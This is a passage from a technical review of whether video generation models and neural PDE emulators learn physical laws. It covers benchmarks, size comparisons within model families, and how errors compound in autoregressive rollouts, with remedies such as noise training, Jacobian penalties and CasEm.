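The lamp study only partly supports the claim that scaling is enough. Ordinary video training made it easy for the generators to learn a new law from a few thousand clips, without anyone writing that law into the loss. But internet video alone had not taught them to swing the lamp properly, and the study covers only a few simple mechanical systems, mostly filmed from the side against a black background. A robot developer could reasonably expect good predictions for the kinds of push in the adaptation data and for pushes slightly outside it, but neither study justifies trusting a prediction for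 a push twice as hard.

### What models trained on orbits have learned

Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the model's output obeys it in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, that a model should be able to use the law for a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in unseen solar systems.

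They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and when software searched for formulas that described its predictions, the results made no physical sense. One formula left out distance and contained only a cosine of a cosine of a mass. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different formula. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model relied on separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

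In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors in a rollout wouldn't send the planet into the sun.

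What the model learned depended on how much of the past it could use. With 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. Johannes Kepler likewise described orbits by their shape. With only two past positions, just enough to determine a position and a speed, the model encoded the force almost perfectly, as Newton's account requires. The version with 100 positions predicted more accurately because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise.

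The ellipse is the better choice for a simulator that only has to continue the motion it is shown, but a planner needs the law of force because its actions change the system. If a rocket engine fires halfway through an orbit, the law still applies but the old ellipse does not. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that has learned the law could handle truly new situations. Their experiments did not include such interventions, but the tests with edited earthquakes did. A model that merely continued the lamp's earlier swing would have failed most of those 63 tests. Five of the six video models passed at least 53, so on that one system, at least, they did more than continue the earlier motion.

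### An experiment that would settle the question

Kang and colleagues controlled all of their models' training data, but the models were small and mostly not pretrained. Li and colleagues used large pretrained models, and nobody knows exactly what was in their pretraining data. A decisive test would need a pretrained model and a law of motion that can't have been in its pretraining data.

An invented law of motion would help show whether a video model learns laws or copies similar examples. A simulator could make a sliding block's stopping distance grow with the cube of its launch speed instead of the square. Researchers would train the model on launches of up to 0.9 metres per second, with the fastest block sliding 20 cm, and then test it at 1.35 metres per second. A model that copies the nearest example would show the block stopping after about 20 cm. One that falls back on ordinary friction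 from its pretraining would show about 45 cm, and one that has learned the new rule would show about 68 cm. These differences are large enough to measure easily.

To separate the three requirements, the researchers would run each test after one second of true video, then from a single frame and the push command, and then over several windows of the model's own output. They would include launches 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% beyond the training range, since a single average would not show where the predictions fail. Finally, they would repeat all the tests with several sizes of model from the same family, both pretrained and trained from scratch, keeping the block videos the same.

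Future tests should measure how far beyond the training range a model's predictions stay within a stated error, such as the 1.5 cm allowed when choosing between the two pushes. If that distance grows steadily with model size and the amount of pretraining video, the failures Kang and colleagues found came mainly from working at a small scale. If it stays at 10% or 20% for every model size, developers will have to record or simulate nearly every kind of push a planner might consider.

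## Does physical accuracy improve with size and data?

Published comparisons of small and large video generators have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers score the clips in different ways. Some ask people or AI models whether the motion looks right. Others compare the clip with a recording or simulation of the same event, or measure a quantity in it, such as how fast a ball falls. Each method can reward a model for something other than physical accuracy.

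### Asking a judge

In *PhyWorldBench*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on human raters. They wrote 1,050 prompts, generated a video for each prompt with each of 12 models, and had three people answer yes-or-no questions about whether each clip showed the right objects and event, and whether the expected physical effects followed. The best model, Pika 2.0, met both criteria in 26.2% of its clips.

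People often disagree about how physically accurate a video is. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two people's ratings put a pair of clips in the same order only 57% of the time. AI judges are cheaper but less reliable. Gu and colleagues found that vision-language models tended to explain away impossible events unless told that the video was AI-generated. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on a mix of correct clips and clips that broke a physical law. The best model classified 66% correctly, and two of the others did little better than guessing.

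Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. VideoPhy, a widely used benchmark, has an automatic judge trained on human ratings. *PhysVid* (Pathak, Arani and colleagues, 2026) lists published VideoPhy physics scores for one model, CogVideoX-5B, that range from 0.26 to 0.53. That spread is wider than most of the differences these papers report between models.

### Comparing a clip with what really happened

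Physics-IQ, the best-known test of this kind, uses recordings of real events such as falling dominoes. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), each recording lasts eight seconds. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that segment, and generates the remaining five. Software marks the pixels that change in the real and generated clips and compares the two patterns. Its makers filmed every scene twice, because a real event doesn't unfold exactly the same way each time.

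Developers now report Physics-IQ scores when they release models, and some optimise for them directly. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) warns that errors in the benchmark can therefore affect how developers build models, and offers a repaired version with better prompts and fewer false detections of motion. A high score may also reflect how clips were selected. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* report includes runs in which a separate model picked the best of several generated clips. This is a legitimate way to use a generator, but the score then depends on the picker as well as the generator.

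Simpler pixel measures can be badly misleading. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with a baseline that repeated the opening frame for the whole clip. The baseline beat every model on two standard measures of image similarity. On PSNR, which depends on the average pixel error, it scored 37.8, while the best model scored 30.3. It also had the lowest error in how far objects moved, because many models moved objects in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

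For example, if the 5 cm sliding block never moves in an overhead video of a square metre of table, the clip is wrong only where the block started and where it should have ended, about 0.5% of the frame. A model that slides the block to the wrong place scores no better, and any background flicker worsens its score.

Physics-IQ's comparison of moving regions avoids this problem and gave the frozen clip a score of zero. But developers who track only image similarity could choose models that generate less motion. Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, compared eight models with simulated references and found that models with higher structural similarity, another image measure, had larger errors in objects' 3D paths (correlation 0.89).

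### Recovering physical quantities

The third approach estimates a physical quantity from the clip. To estimate gravity, Li and colleagues recreate the same scene in a simulator with many values of gravity and pick the simulation whose object positions best match the generated video. When they tested the method on the simulator's own videos, typical errors were 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for starting speed.

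The method has to assume that everything else in the scene is as specified. A sliding block slows at a rate of μg, the friction coefficient times gravity, so its motion reveals only the product. With μ = 0.4 and the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², it slows at 0.65 m/s², the same rate as a block on Earth with μ = 0.066. So if a model got the friction wrong, the software could attribute the error to gravity.

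Many generated clips also contain too little usable motion. People judged only 23% of CogVideoX-1.5's clips measurable, compared with 96% for MiniMax-H3. The researchers based each model's score on the tenth of its results that measured the quantity most precisely, and they counted an unmeasurable result as a 100% error. An error near 100% may therefore mean that the motion couldn't be measured, rather than that gravity was twice as strong as it should be.

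Thozhiyoor and colleagues avoid absolute units by putting two objects in each scene. For example, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps and should arrive together. If a quantity that should be equal for both objects comes out as A for one and B for the other, the score is 1 − |A − B|/(A + B). One block taking three times as long as the other gives 0.5. A clip in which objects don't move in roughly the expected direction scores zero. The score can be computed without knowing the scale or frame rate, but a video in which both objects fall too slowly could still score 1.

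In an earlier study, *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor and colleagues reported that generated objects fall as if gravity were weaker than Earth's. They also found that the models broke Galileo's rule that a ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to land.

### Where models stand in late 2026

Gao and colleagues ran the broadest quantitative test, in which eight models each made four clips for each of 40 tasks covering mechanics, light, fluids, melting, magnetism and more. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89 and the largest Cosmos 3 model with 42.46. CogVideoX-1.5 came last with 18.81. Animations that the researchers computed from the correct laws averaged 97.53 on the physics part of the score.

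A score of 57.76 includes partial credit, so it isn't the percentage of clips that were correct. On most measures, a clip gets half marks when its error equals a preset tolerance (20% for one pendulum test) and fewer as the error grows. Another 15 points depend on whether objects stay visible and consistent, so a smooth video with completely wrong physics can still score up to 15.

The results for individual tasks are more useful to a robot developer. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, where the right answer is a still picture. On free fall, every clip passed the consistency check, but the average score was 26.61. Cosmos 3 and MiniMax-H3 scored about 98 on whether blocks of different mass slide the same way. The best score was 26.06 on a collision between two equal masses, and 28.84 on a block sliding up a rough slope and back down.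 Pushing objects around a table involves a lot of contact and friction, which these models handle badly.

PhysResponse tests whether video generators change the outcome correctly when the physical conditions change. Li and colleagues generated 4,000 clips from 100 simulated scenes with household objects, stating the gravity, friction and starting speed in the prompt. The lowest typical error of any model was 73.5% for gravity, 68.7% for friction and 53.5% for speed. Within scenes, the correlation between the requested gravity and the gravity recovered from the clips was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for the simulator's own videos. In one clip meant to show the Moon's gravity, MiniMax-H3 produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², about seven times the correct value and more than Earth's gravity.

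Most of these models weren't trained to read physical constants from text, and a robot on Earth doesn't need to simulate conditions on the Moon. The results for speed matter more, because a planner chooses how hard to push. Li and colleagues therefore built 51 pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one doesn't. A model passes a pair only if it gets both outcomes right. The best model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, scored 42.1%.

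Random guessing would get both clips in a pair right 25% of the time. A model that ignored the change between the two clips and always showed the same outcome would get half the single clips right but none of the pairs. PhysRVG, a version of Wan trained further to improve its physics, did almost exactly this. It moved objects about 1% of the correct distance, got about 50% of single clips right and failed every pair. MiniMax-H3 got 67% to 70% of the single clips near the tipping point right, but only 19% to 23% of the pairs.

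Even these scores are inflated, because the prompts described the expected outcome. Without that description, the ten models scored between 0% and 12% on the same pairs. A planner can't include the outcome in its prompt, because it is using the model to predict that outcome.

There is less evidence on closed models. On Thozhiyoor and colleagues' two-object test, Google's Gemini Omni scored 0.409 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.379, slightly behind the openly available 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 at 0.419. Real recordings score between 0.88 and 1.00 on the eight phenomena. All the generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Neither high visual quality nor a large company's resources guaranteed accurate physics. In NVIDIA's human ratings of overall quality, published with *Cosmos 3*, Veo 3.1 passed 91.3% of the checks on clips made from text.

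The published comparisons for Sora 2 rely on judges. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), an AI system wrote and answered questions about each clip. Sora 2 scored 0.69 on physics and Veo 3 scored 0.68, both well ahead of Wan 2.1 and Cosmos. This judging is unreliable, since Gao and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 answered only 64.6% of the benchmark's physics questions correctly. In *MMGR* (2025), 86% of Sora 2's clips were judged physically accurate, compared with 71% of Veo 3's. Those percentages imply only about 50 clips per model, so the gap is less than two standard errors.

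### Comparing sizes within one family

Several groups have tested the effect of scale by comparing a small and a large model from the same family. Ranking models from different companies is much weaker evidence, because those models also differ in training data, design and age.

In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested video models without generating any video. They made pairs of simulated clips that looked alike, except that one broke a physical law, for example by letting a ball bounce too high. They added the same noise to both clips and measured how well the model removed it. A model that has learned the physics should restore the correct clip more accurately. The error is the share of pairs in which it doesn't, so guessing gives 50%.

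Pathak and colleagues compared two sizes of Wan 2.1 on VideoPhy as a baseline for their own small model. The table shows their results alongside size comparisons from the other benchmarks.

| Tested by | Models | Measure | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues | Cosmos 2.5, 2B and 14B | Two-object score (higher is better) | 0.148 | 0.199 |
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues | Wan 2.2, 5B and 14B | Two-object score (higher is better) | 0.205 | 0.419 |
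| Yuan and colleagues | Wan 2.1, 1.3B and 14B | Wrong preferences (lower is better) | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues | CogVideoX, 2B and 5B | Wrong preferences (lower is better) | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| Gu and colleagues | Cosmos, 7B and 14B | Clips people passed (higher is better) | 17.8% | 18.4% |
| Pathak and colleagues | Wan 2.1, 1.3B and 14B | VideoPhy physics (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
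| Li and colleagues | Wan 2.2, 5B and 14B | Gravity error (lower is better) | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Wan 2.2, 5B and 14B | Both outcomes right, most detailed prompts (higher is better) | 8.3% | 42.1% |

The larger model is usually better, but the size of the gain ranges from nothing to a fivefold improvement. In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, average scores rose with size in both model families, so their conclusion that making a network larger does not improve its physical consistency is too strong. The gains were uneven, however. The larger Cosmos gained 0.24 on friction and 0.18 on pendulums, but lost 0.09 on how high balls bounce. The larger Wan gained on seven of the eight phenomena and lost 0.05 on momentum, where both versions scored close to zero.

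With 529 scenes spread over eight phenomena, Cosmos's gain on friction is about five standard errors and its loss on bouncing is about two. A loss of that size on one of eight phenomena could easily be chance. The friction gain is real, but it may not mean that the larger model simulates friction more accurately. In an example that Thozhiyoor and colleagues published, the small Cosmos left both blocks sitting on their ramps, which scores zero, so a larger model can gain a lot just by making the blocks slide.

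The two Wan 2.2 models differ in more than size. The small one generates video at 24 frames per second and the large one at 16. The large one also takes about nine times as long to generate a clip, although it has only 2.8 times as many parameters. The Cosmos models are a cleaner comparison because they share a resolution, frame rate and clip length. Among them, a sevenfold increase in parameters raised the score by only 0.05.

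Version changes can also look like effects of size. Gu and colleagues reported that larger models consistently did better on basic physics, based partly on CogVideoX-1.5-5B beating CogVideoX-2B. Yuan and colleagues also tested the original CogVideoX-5B and found it slightly worse than CogVideoX-2B. CogVideoX-1.5-5B, a newer version of the same size, cut the error to 43.8%, so the version change helped more than the extra parameters. Gu and colleagues' other pair, the two Cosmos models, differed by 0.6 points over 1,050 prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

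Most of the improvement in Yuan and colleagues' Wan result came from liquids, although they also described larger models as consistently better. The average error fell from 57% to 45% over the three liquid scenarios, but only from 44.7% to 43.3% over the five scenarios with solid objects, which matter more to a robot arm. In 62% of the sliding-block comparisons, the large model rated the impossible clip as more likely. The researchers suggest that impossible motion can be visually simpler, and so easier for a network to predict.

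The choice of measure can reverse the result. On PhysResponse, the larger Wan model moved objects 63% of the correct distance and the smaller one 6%. The larger model also had lower errors for gravity, friction and speed. But the smaller one scored higher on both measures of image similarity, presumably because it changed so little of the picture.

### Physics-aware training on a small model

Pathak and colleagues built PhysVid by adding layers to the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 that accept a separate physical description for each 0.7 seconds of video. An AI model wrote these descriptions for about 53,000 training clips. When generating a video, the software writes descriptions of physically impossible events and steers the model away from them. PhysVid has 1.7 billion parameters and scored 0.32 for physics on VideoPhy, compared with 0.24 for the 14-billion-parameter Wan.

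Training matters at least as much as size in this comparison, but PhysVid's lead over the large Wan is uncertain. Another group's paper gave the same 14-billion-parameter Wan a score of 0.35, which would put Wan ahead. On VideoPhy2, a later version of the benchmark, PhysVid led by only 0.64 to 0.59. PhysVid also followed its prompts less well, scoring 0.43 against 0.52. About three-fifths of its improvement over the original small model came from ordinary further training on the same physics-rich clips, without the added descriptions.

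### What simulated training clips can add

Ordinary video rarely shows the same scene twice with one physical quantity changed, but a simulator can produce as many such clips as a developer wants. Li and colleagues made 72,000 clips for PhysResponse from 24,000 simulation runs, each filmed from three angles. The clips cover 20 kinds of everyday interaction, including objects sliding down slopes, knocking each other over and falling off supports. Gravity ranges from the Moon's to 24 m/s², about two and a half times Earth's.

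They trained the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 further on 16 of the 20 kinds of interaction and held out the other four. They also added a small module that passes the stated numbers directly to the network, because text poorly conveys the difference between a friction of 0.28 and one of 0.40. The better of the two main versions cut the speed error from 85.8% to 45.6%, the gravity error from 94.9% to 69.1% and the friction error from 130.3% to 70.6%. All three errors were lower than those of the 14-billion-parameter Wan without this training.

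The model's gravity error on the held-out interactions also fell, from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6% depending on the version, and its speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. This suggests that it learned something about speed that carries over between kinds of scenes. However, the test had only 20 cases, and the held-out scenes used familiar objects and familiar ranges of gravity, friction and speed.

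The gains also appeared outside the researchers' own simulator. Errors for gravity and ramp friction fell on real videos from another benchmark. On 100 scenes from PhysInOne, a different simulated dataset, the generated motion was closer to the reference than motion from models that PhysInOne's makers had trained on that part of the dataset.

Training on simulated clips improved the small model's estimates of speed and gravity more than its predictions of outcomes. The better version of the trained model got both outcomes right in 15.0% of pairs with one style of prompt and 10.2% with another, up from 0% and 8.3%. The 14-billion-parameter Wan did much better without this training, scoring 30.7% and 42.1%. Nobody has published a test that trains both sizes on the same simulated clips.

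Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a similar dataset in *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation*, simulating 130,000 clips with known forces, masses, friction and bounciness. Their model, also based on the 5-billion-parameter Wan, takes these values as separate inputs and uses a mask of each object in the first frame to match values to objects. This gives it a friction setting, which most video generators lack, but it remains untested whether training on such clips improves robot policies.

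### What two sizes can and can't show

Thozhiyoor and colleagues' test covers only two sizes each of Cosmos and Wan, too few to establish a curve for forecasting. The following estimates assume that the distance from a perfect score shrinks as a power of model size, as training losses often do. For Cosmos, the distance fell from 0.852 to 0.801 as the model grew sevenfold, so halving the remaining distance would take a model about three billion times larger. For Wan, the distance fell from 0.795 to 0.581 as the model grew 2.8-fold, so halving it would take a model about ten times larger.

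These two forecasts use the same test and formula but differ by a factor of several hundred million, so neither is reliable. Accuracy may also not follow a power law. It could level off because the training videos lack certain situations, or jump when a model becomes able to track two objects in contact. Even testing a third model size would barely distinguish these cases, especially with scores as noisy as those above.

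In the data I've seen, larger models more often produce the right event at all, which alone can raise their scores considerably. It is less clear that their motion is more accurate, particularly for solid objects. On at least some measures, training a small model on physics-rich or simulated clips can improve it about as much as making it several times larger. Models ten or a hundred times bigger could still bring large gains, but nobody has published tests of them.

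A better experiment would train at least four sizes of one model on the same data, with the same video compression and frame rate. It would then repeat the series with a tenth of the data, to separate the effect of data from the effect of size. The most useful measure would be paired outcomes, with no hint of the answer in the prompt, because that comes closest to a planner comparing two pushes. The experiment would also report errors in centimetres and include a frozen clip and a correct simulation to mark the two ends of the scale.

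The test would need many more than 51 pairs, because with 51 a score of 42% has a standard error of about 7 points. Detecting a 5-point difference between two sizes at two standard errors would take around 800 pairs per model. The 14-billion Cosmos took 74 minutes to make one clip on an older data-centre chip. At that rate, the test would take about 2,000 hours of chip time, which is little compared with training the model. Because training the series is expensive, the test probably has to come from a company that already makes several sizes. NVIDIA is well placed to run it with its three sizes of Cosmos 3, provided that all three were trained on the same data.

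## How errors grow when a learned simulator runs on its own output

Errors in a long video are hard to measure because nobody has the true state of the scene for every frame. Researchers who build neural emulators don't have this problem because they start with a numerical solver, a program that divides space into a grid and advances a physical equation, such as those for heat or air flow, in small time steps. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) describes the usual recipe, in which the solver runs from many random starting states and a network learns from those runs to predict the next state from the current one. Once trained, the network runs on its own output, as a video generator does.

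Emulators are attractive because they are fast. In one comparison on a two-dimensional flow, a classical solver took 31 minutes and a plain network took four seconds (from the talk *Modeling Accurate Long Rollouts with Temporal Neural PDE Solvers* by Lippe, Veeling and colleagues). The solver can supply the correct state at every step, so researchers can trace each part of the emulator's error to its source.

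### A recursion for the error

Let u(n) be the solver's state after n steps and û(n) the emulator's, with both starting from the same state. One solver step is P and one network step is f. The error e(n) = û(n) − u(n) then changes as follows:

e(n+1) = f(û(n)) − P(u(n)) = [f(û(n)) − f(u(n))] + [f(u(n)) − P(u(n))]

The last bracket is the one-step error. The bracket before it is the change in the network's output that results from an input that was already slightly wrong. For small errors, this change is roughly the old error times the amplification, a. Writing d for the one-step error gives

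e(n+1) ≈ d + a·e(n)

Teacher forcing reduces d, but nothing in it controls a.

If a and d stay constant, the error is d after one step, d + a·d after two, and in general

e(n) = d·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = d·(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

or simply n·d when a = 1. Suppose that d is 0.4% of the size of the state and that a rollout becomes useless when its error reaches 50%. The table shows how many steps the rollout lasts, and how many it would last with half the one-step error.

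| Amplification per step | One-step error 0.4% | One-step error 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no limit (error levels off at 4%) | no limit (levels off at 2%) |
| 1.0 | 125 steps | 250 steps |
| 1.05 | 41 steps | 53 steps |
| 1.1 | 27 steps | 34 steps |
| 1.5 | 10 steps | 12 steps |

Without amplification, halving the one-step error doubles the horizon. At an amplification of 1.1, halving it extends the horizon only from 27 steps to about 34, and even a tenfold cut extends it only to about 51, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the model's accuracy when errors amplify. This weakens the case for scaling as a route to long rollouts, since lower training loss mainly reduces the one-step error. Halving the excess amplification, from 0.1 to 0.05, would help more than halving the one-step error, extending the horizon to 41 steps.

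The formula is a simplification, because a state may contain thousands of numbers, and an error in one part can grow while an error in another shrinks. *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves a version in which a is the largest factor by which the network can stretch any difference between two states, so the formula becomes an upper bound. The one-step errors may also partly cancel. If they pointed in random, unrelated directions and a were 1, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of steps and would take more than 15,000 steps to reach 50%. Errors in video models may not grow this slowly, because those in the lamp study grew faster than independent errors would have.

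### Chaos, and the instability a network adds

Some error growth comes from the physical system itself. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states drift apart exponentially, so even a perfect emulator would lose the true trajectory if it started from a slightly wrong measurement. On average, a small error grows by a factor of e^λ per step, where λ is the leading Lyapunov exponent. Over 1/λ steps, called the Lyapunov time, it grows about 2.7-fold.

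Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, measured λ for four chaotic equations in one dimension. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a common test case, λ was 0.0175 per emulator step, which means errors grow by a factor of about 1.018 each step. For the Nikolaevskiy equation, where each step covered much more time, λ was 0.0918, a factor of about 1.096. Error growth of about 1.1 per step can therefore come entirely from the real dynamics, in which case a better model won't reduce it.

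One of their Kuramoto–Sivashinsky emulators had a one-step error of 0.4%, but its rollout error passed 50% within four steps. By the formula above, the equation's chaos alone would have taken about 67 steps to produce that much error. To reach it in four, the error must grow roughly 4.6-fold per step, so nearly all of the growth came from the network.

A plot of the rollout error can't separate these two causes, so Bangera and Gupta calculated what the error would have been without the second. They recorded the one-step mistakes an emulator made along the true trajectory, then used the solver's response to small changes to carry those mistakes forward. The amplification ratio is the actual error divided by this calculated error, both measured after one Lyapunov time. A ratio of 1 means the emulator's mistakes grow as much as they would under the real dynamics.

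For one small emulator of a different equation, the actual and hypothetical errors matched. For another small emulator of the same equation, the actual error was 0.84, more than six times the hypothetical error of about 0.13. Across 21 combinations of equation, network design and network size, the typical ratio of actual to hypothetical error ranged from about 0.5 to 40. The networks had at most about 34,000 parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how often large models have the problem.

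Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, traced much of the added instability to how an emulator takes its step. They trained 29 emulators on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Two of them predicted the next state directly. The other 27 predicted a rate of change, and a numerical integrator used it to update the current state. In the simplest version,

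û(n+1) = û(n) + Δt·N(û(n))

where N is the network and Δt the length of the step. Most of the emulators used a step of 0.001 time units. With so short a step, the new state is almost a copy of the old one, so an error in the old state passes through at nearly the same size and the amplification stays close to 1.

To measure how fast errors grow, Ainslie and colleagues computed each emulator's Jacobian, the table of how much every output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of error grows in one step, and calculating it takes one state and no rollout. The value was 1.049 and 1.062 for the two direct emulators and about 1.0002 for two typical integrator models. The extra 5% or 6% compounds over a thousand steps per unit of time. The direct emulators amplified errors about 500 times as fast as the equation's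 own chaos does, and their rollouts failed within tens to a few hundred steps. The integrator models amplified errors at about the same rate as the equation's chaos, and their errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

This is good evidence that step design matters, but the comparison covers only two direct emulators and one equation. The integrator also forces the amplification close to 1, even if the network has learned the wrong physics. Ainslie and colleagues checked for this by comparing the tiny departures from 1 with the value implied by the equation's linear part, and found agreement to within a factor of 1.5. Some integrator models still drifted in the longest rollouts because their one-step errors were too large.

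The benefit probably depends on taking short steps. Bangera and Gupta's emulators also added the network's output to the current state, but each of their Kuramoto–Sivashinsky steps covered 0.25 time units, 250 times as long. One of these emulators was the one that failed within four steps.

### Training a network to stop amplifying its mistakes

One remedy adds random noise to the network's input during training and keeps the clean next state as the target. The network then learns to pull a slightly wrong state back towards the right trajectory. Small noise of size σ adds σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the network's Jacobian to the average loss. It therefore discourages the network from amplifying small changes in its input in any direction, even where the real physics amplifies them.

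Rollout training gives the network practice that teacher forcing leaves out, by making it take several steps in a row on its own output and penalising the later errors as well. Errors can still grow large over long rollouts. *CasEm* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) trained all its baseline emulators this way, starting with single steps and gradually lengthening the rollouts. On a simplified model of air flow around the globe, one network's error was 2.5% after a single three-hour step, 16% after 50 steps and 136% after 500.

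Penalising the Jacobian is more direct. Bangera and Gupta ran an emulator forward during training, found the direction of its error, and penalised any difference between the network's response and the solver's along that direction. Whether this helped depended almost entirely on the amplification ratio. In all 20 training runs with a ratio of at least 4, the penalty reduced the error after one Lyapunov time, by a factor of about 8 for the smaller networks and 55 for the larger ones. It reduced the error by more than 10% in only 1 of the 34 runs with a ratio of 1.25 or less, and made the error about 1.7 times larger for the smaller networks in that group.

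The penalty fails in those cases because the network loses some one-step accuracy in matching the solver's response, with no benefit if it wasn't adding any amplification. The new error is roughly the old error times the factor by which one-step error grew, divided by the amplification ratio. Among the smaller networks with some excess amplification, one-step error typically grew 2.2-fold, which leaves 37% of the original error at a ratio of 6 but 110% at a ratio of 2. Bangera and Gupta chose the cut-offs of 1.25 and 4 after looking at the results, though nearby values gave a similar split.

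The simpler noise method did about as well as the Jacobian penalty. Noise improved 9 of the 11 small-network runs with high ratios, and the penalty's overall advantage was small enough to be due to chance. In the one comparison on a larger network, well-tuned noise beat the penalty in all five runs. Noise is also easier to apply because it doesn't need a differentiable solver.

### Fine detail that the loss neglects

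Other remedies reduce the mistakes themselves, especially in fine detail. Suppose a fluid's state is a broad wave of height 1 with a ripple of height 0.01 on top. Erasing the ripple adds only one ten-thousandth of the wave's squared size to a network's loss, so training does little to correct this mistake. This tendency to learn large, smooth patterns and neglect fine ones is called spectral bias. Waves of different lengths interact in a nonlinear equation, so the missing ripple slightly changes the broad wave, and after many rollout steps the error is large enough to see.

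In *PDE-Refiner* (2023), Lippe, Veeling and colleagues identified this neglect as the main obstacle to long, accurate rollouts and proposed a fix borrowed from image generators. The network first predicts the next state as usual. The software then adds a little noise to that prediction, has the network remove it, and repeats this with weaker and weaker noise. Noise hides anything much fainter than itself, so each pass makes the network work on features of a different strength, ending with the faintest. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), three refinement passes were enough to extend stable rollouts substantially.

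Lippe and colleagues report a gain of up to 30% more steps. Their method increased the network's runtime on the two-dimensional flow from 4 seconds to 16, which is still more than a hundred times faster than the classical solver. A 30% gain is about what we would expect from the recursion in a chaotic system, where reducing the one-step error extends an accurate rollout only slightly.

In tests on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, *On conditional diffusion models for PDE simulations* (2024) found that PDE-Refiner captured fine detail better than any competing method at the start of a rollout, but greatly exaggerated that detail later. *ReAl* (2026) tries to correct this kind of drift by running several random rollouts from the same state, scoring each for accuracy over its full length, and training the refining network to favour the corrections that led to good long forecasts.

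Spectral bias can also keep a simulator stable. In Ainslie and colleagues' experiments, a simple integrator applied to the exact equation at that step size would have blown up, because the finest waves change too fast for it. The learned version stayed stable because the network's rate of change was too smooth at those scales, which also made its fine detail less accurate.

### A separate model for the large-scale state

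Li, Ding and Li's CasEm leaves the emulator as it is and adds a second, much smaller model that predicts only a few totals or averages. It uses quantities that evolve almost independently of the details. A molecule's centre of mass, for example, moves in a straight line if no outside force acts on it, however its atoms jiggle. At each step, the small model's forecast corrects the full emulator's prediction. The emulator's output never feeds into the small model, so the emulator's mistakes can't affect the small model's forecasts.

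This helped most in long rollouts. For a 22-atom molecule over 10,000 steps, CasEm cut one emulator's normalised error from 32.9 to 1.27. But the designer has to choose the averages well. In a simulation of a spreading reaction front, doubling the number of large-scale waves in the small model from 16 to 32 made the overall result worse, because the extra waves were harder to predict. It would have helped if the small model's forecasts had been perfect.

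CasEm's largest test was on climate. Li, Ding and Li used two existing emulators of a global atmosphere model, ACE and Spherical DYffusion, which predict 34 quantities in six-hour steps. The small model tracked the average amount of water in each region at eight heights. The table gives normalised errors over ten-year rollouts of about 14,600 steps. The time-mean error compares ten-year average maps, and the trajectory error compares the states at each step.

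| Emulator | Time-mean error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.158 | 0.941 |
| ACE with CasEm | 0.053 | 0.791 |
| Spherical DYffusion | 0.079 | 0.816 |
| Spherical DYffusion with CasEm | 0.042 | 0.793 |

The correction cut the error in the average climate by 67% for ACE and 46% for Spherical DYffusion, and added less than 3% to the running time. For Spherical DYffusion, the trajectory error fell by only 2.8%. This small reduction is not a flaw in CasEm, because chaos rules out forecasting the weather on a particular day years ahead.

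### Stable rollouts that are not accurate

Before the correction, both climate emulators were stable, in that they kept producing plausible weather for ten years, but they got important statistics wrong. Over South Asia in summer, slow swings in atmospheric moisture passed a high threshold about 31% of the time in Spherical DYffusion, compared with 5% in the reference simulation and 6% with CasEm.

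A less realistic model can have a lower trajectory error. Let s be the strength of a model's departures from the average climate, relative to the real ones, and c the correlation between the two. The model's error, relative to always predicting the average, is then √(1 + s² − 2sc). A simulation with departures of the right strength but no remaining correlation with the truth has s = 1 and c = 0, which gives √2, or about 1.41. A model that always outputs the average scores 1, so it does better on this measure than the realistic simulation, much as a frozen clip scored better on image similarity than videos in which objects moved.

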